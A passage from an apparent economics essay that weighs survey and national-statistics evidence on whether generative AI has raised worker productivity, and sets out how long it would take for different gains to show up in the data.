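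Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that seemed especially suited to chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved 2.8% of their time on average. The study found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and ruled out effects of more than 1%. This is strong evidence that AI had not yet changed what those workers earned, but weaker evidence about productivity, because workers can get more done without being paid more, and because the surveys ended in 2024.

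By mid-2026, American workers' responses to Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey put the time saved by AI at 2.2% of all working hours. Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of only 1.2% of labour after ten years (27% of the cost of 4.6% of the work). Either the workers are overstating their savings, his forecast is already too low, or both. Programmers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI saved them, and some of the time workers save may go on longer breaks or low-value work.

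Taken at face value, a saving of 2.2% over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release comes to about 0.6 points a year, enough to account for most of the 0.7-point acceleration in American productivity. But the acceleration began too early for AI to explain all of it.

### "The gains will come later"

People who defend AI in this way may mean that firms have not reorganised yet, that they are reorganising now but the statistics do not capture it, or that AI is already making up for the fading effect of older technologies. Baily and colleagues give the defence some historical support, noting that the surge in productivity from computers came about fifty years after the basic inventions. But almost any evidence would be consistent with a defence that allows for a fifty-year delay.

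National statistics are also slow to give a verdict. Suppose productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over n years reduces this noise to 1/√n points. For an increase to stand out clearly, it should be at least twice the noise, which takes (2 / increase)² years:

| Extra growth from AI, points a year | Years before it stands out |
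|---|---|
| 1.3 (the OECD's fastest scenario) | 3 |
| 0.7 (the American acceleration since 2022) | 8 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.4 (the OECD's slowest scenario for the United States) | 25 |
| 0.1 (Acemoglu, in terms of labour productivity) | 400 |

Even these times are optimistic, because they assume that economists know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. In the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, Olivier Blanchard, a former IMF chief economist, gave better-than-even odds that AI will add at least half a point. Counting from 2023, economists could not fairly use the national figures to reject his prediction before about 2039. Acemoglu's forecast is too small to ever be confirmed with these figures, but large gains could refute it quickly.

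Other evidence can arrive sooner. If the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey are right, firms should report a productivity gain of around 1.4% by early 2029. If most of them again report no effect, their expectations for the following three years will deserve little weight. If gains are missing because firms have yet to reorganise, those that do should pull ahead of similar firms that don't. Output per hour should show whether they have within about five years of reorganising.

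The J-curve explanation can also be tested. If it is right, spending on training and reorganisation holds down measured productivity growth only while that spending is rising, and growth picks up once it levels off. If by 2034 adoption is near the top of the OECD's range, spending on reorganisation has stopped rising, and productivity has still grown no faster in the sectors that use AI most than in the rest, the hidden gains probably don't exist. The OECD's fastest scenario would also be wrong.

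The argument about fading technologies is the hardest of the three to test, because its supporters can claim that any growth rate would have been lower without AI. Slow growth is not evidence for the argument unless they first estimate how fast the contribution of older technologies is shrinking.

Acemoglu has said he would reconsider his view if AI could automate about 40% of a typical worker's tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024). That is roughly nine times the share of work in his own forecast. Automation on that scale would show that AI's effect was far larger than he thought, but the gains could still stop once those tasks were automated.

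Economists will be able to tell whether AI is a light bulb or a dynamo only in industries where nearly everybody already uses it, because any further gains there must come from better models or new uses. Software will probably be the first such industry. If the value of programmers' output levels off within a few years of their all having agents, even though the models keep improving, that would be strong evidence against the dynamo view. If it keeps rising at the same pace, the light bulb view will be hard to defend, at least for software. Economists will need to measure what the software is worth to its users, because the amount of code has become an almost meaningless measure.
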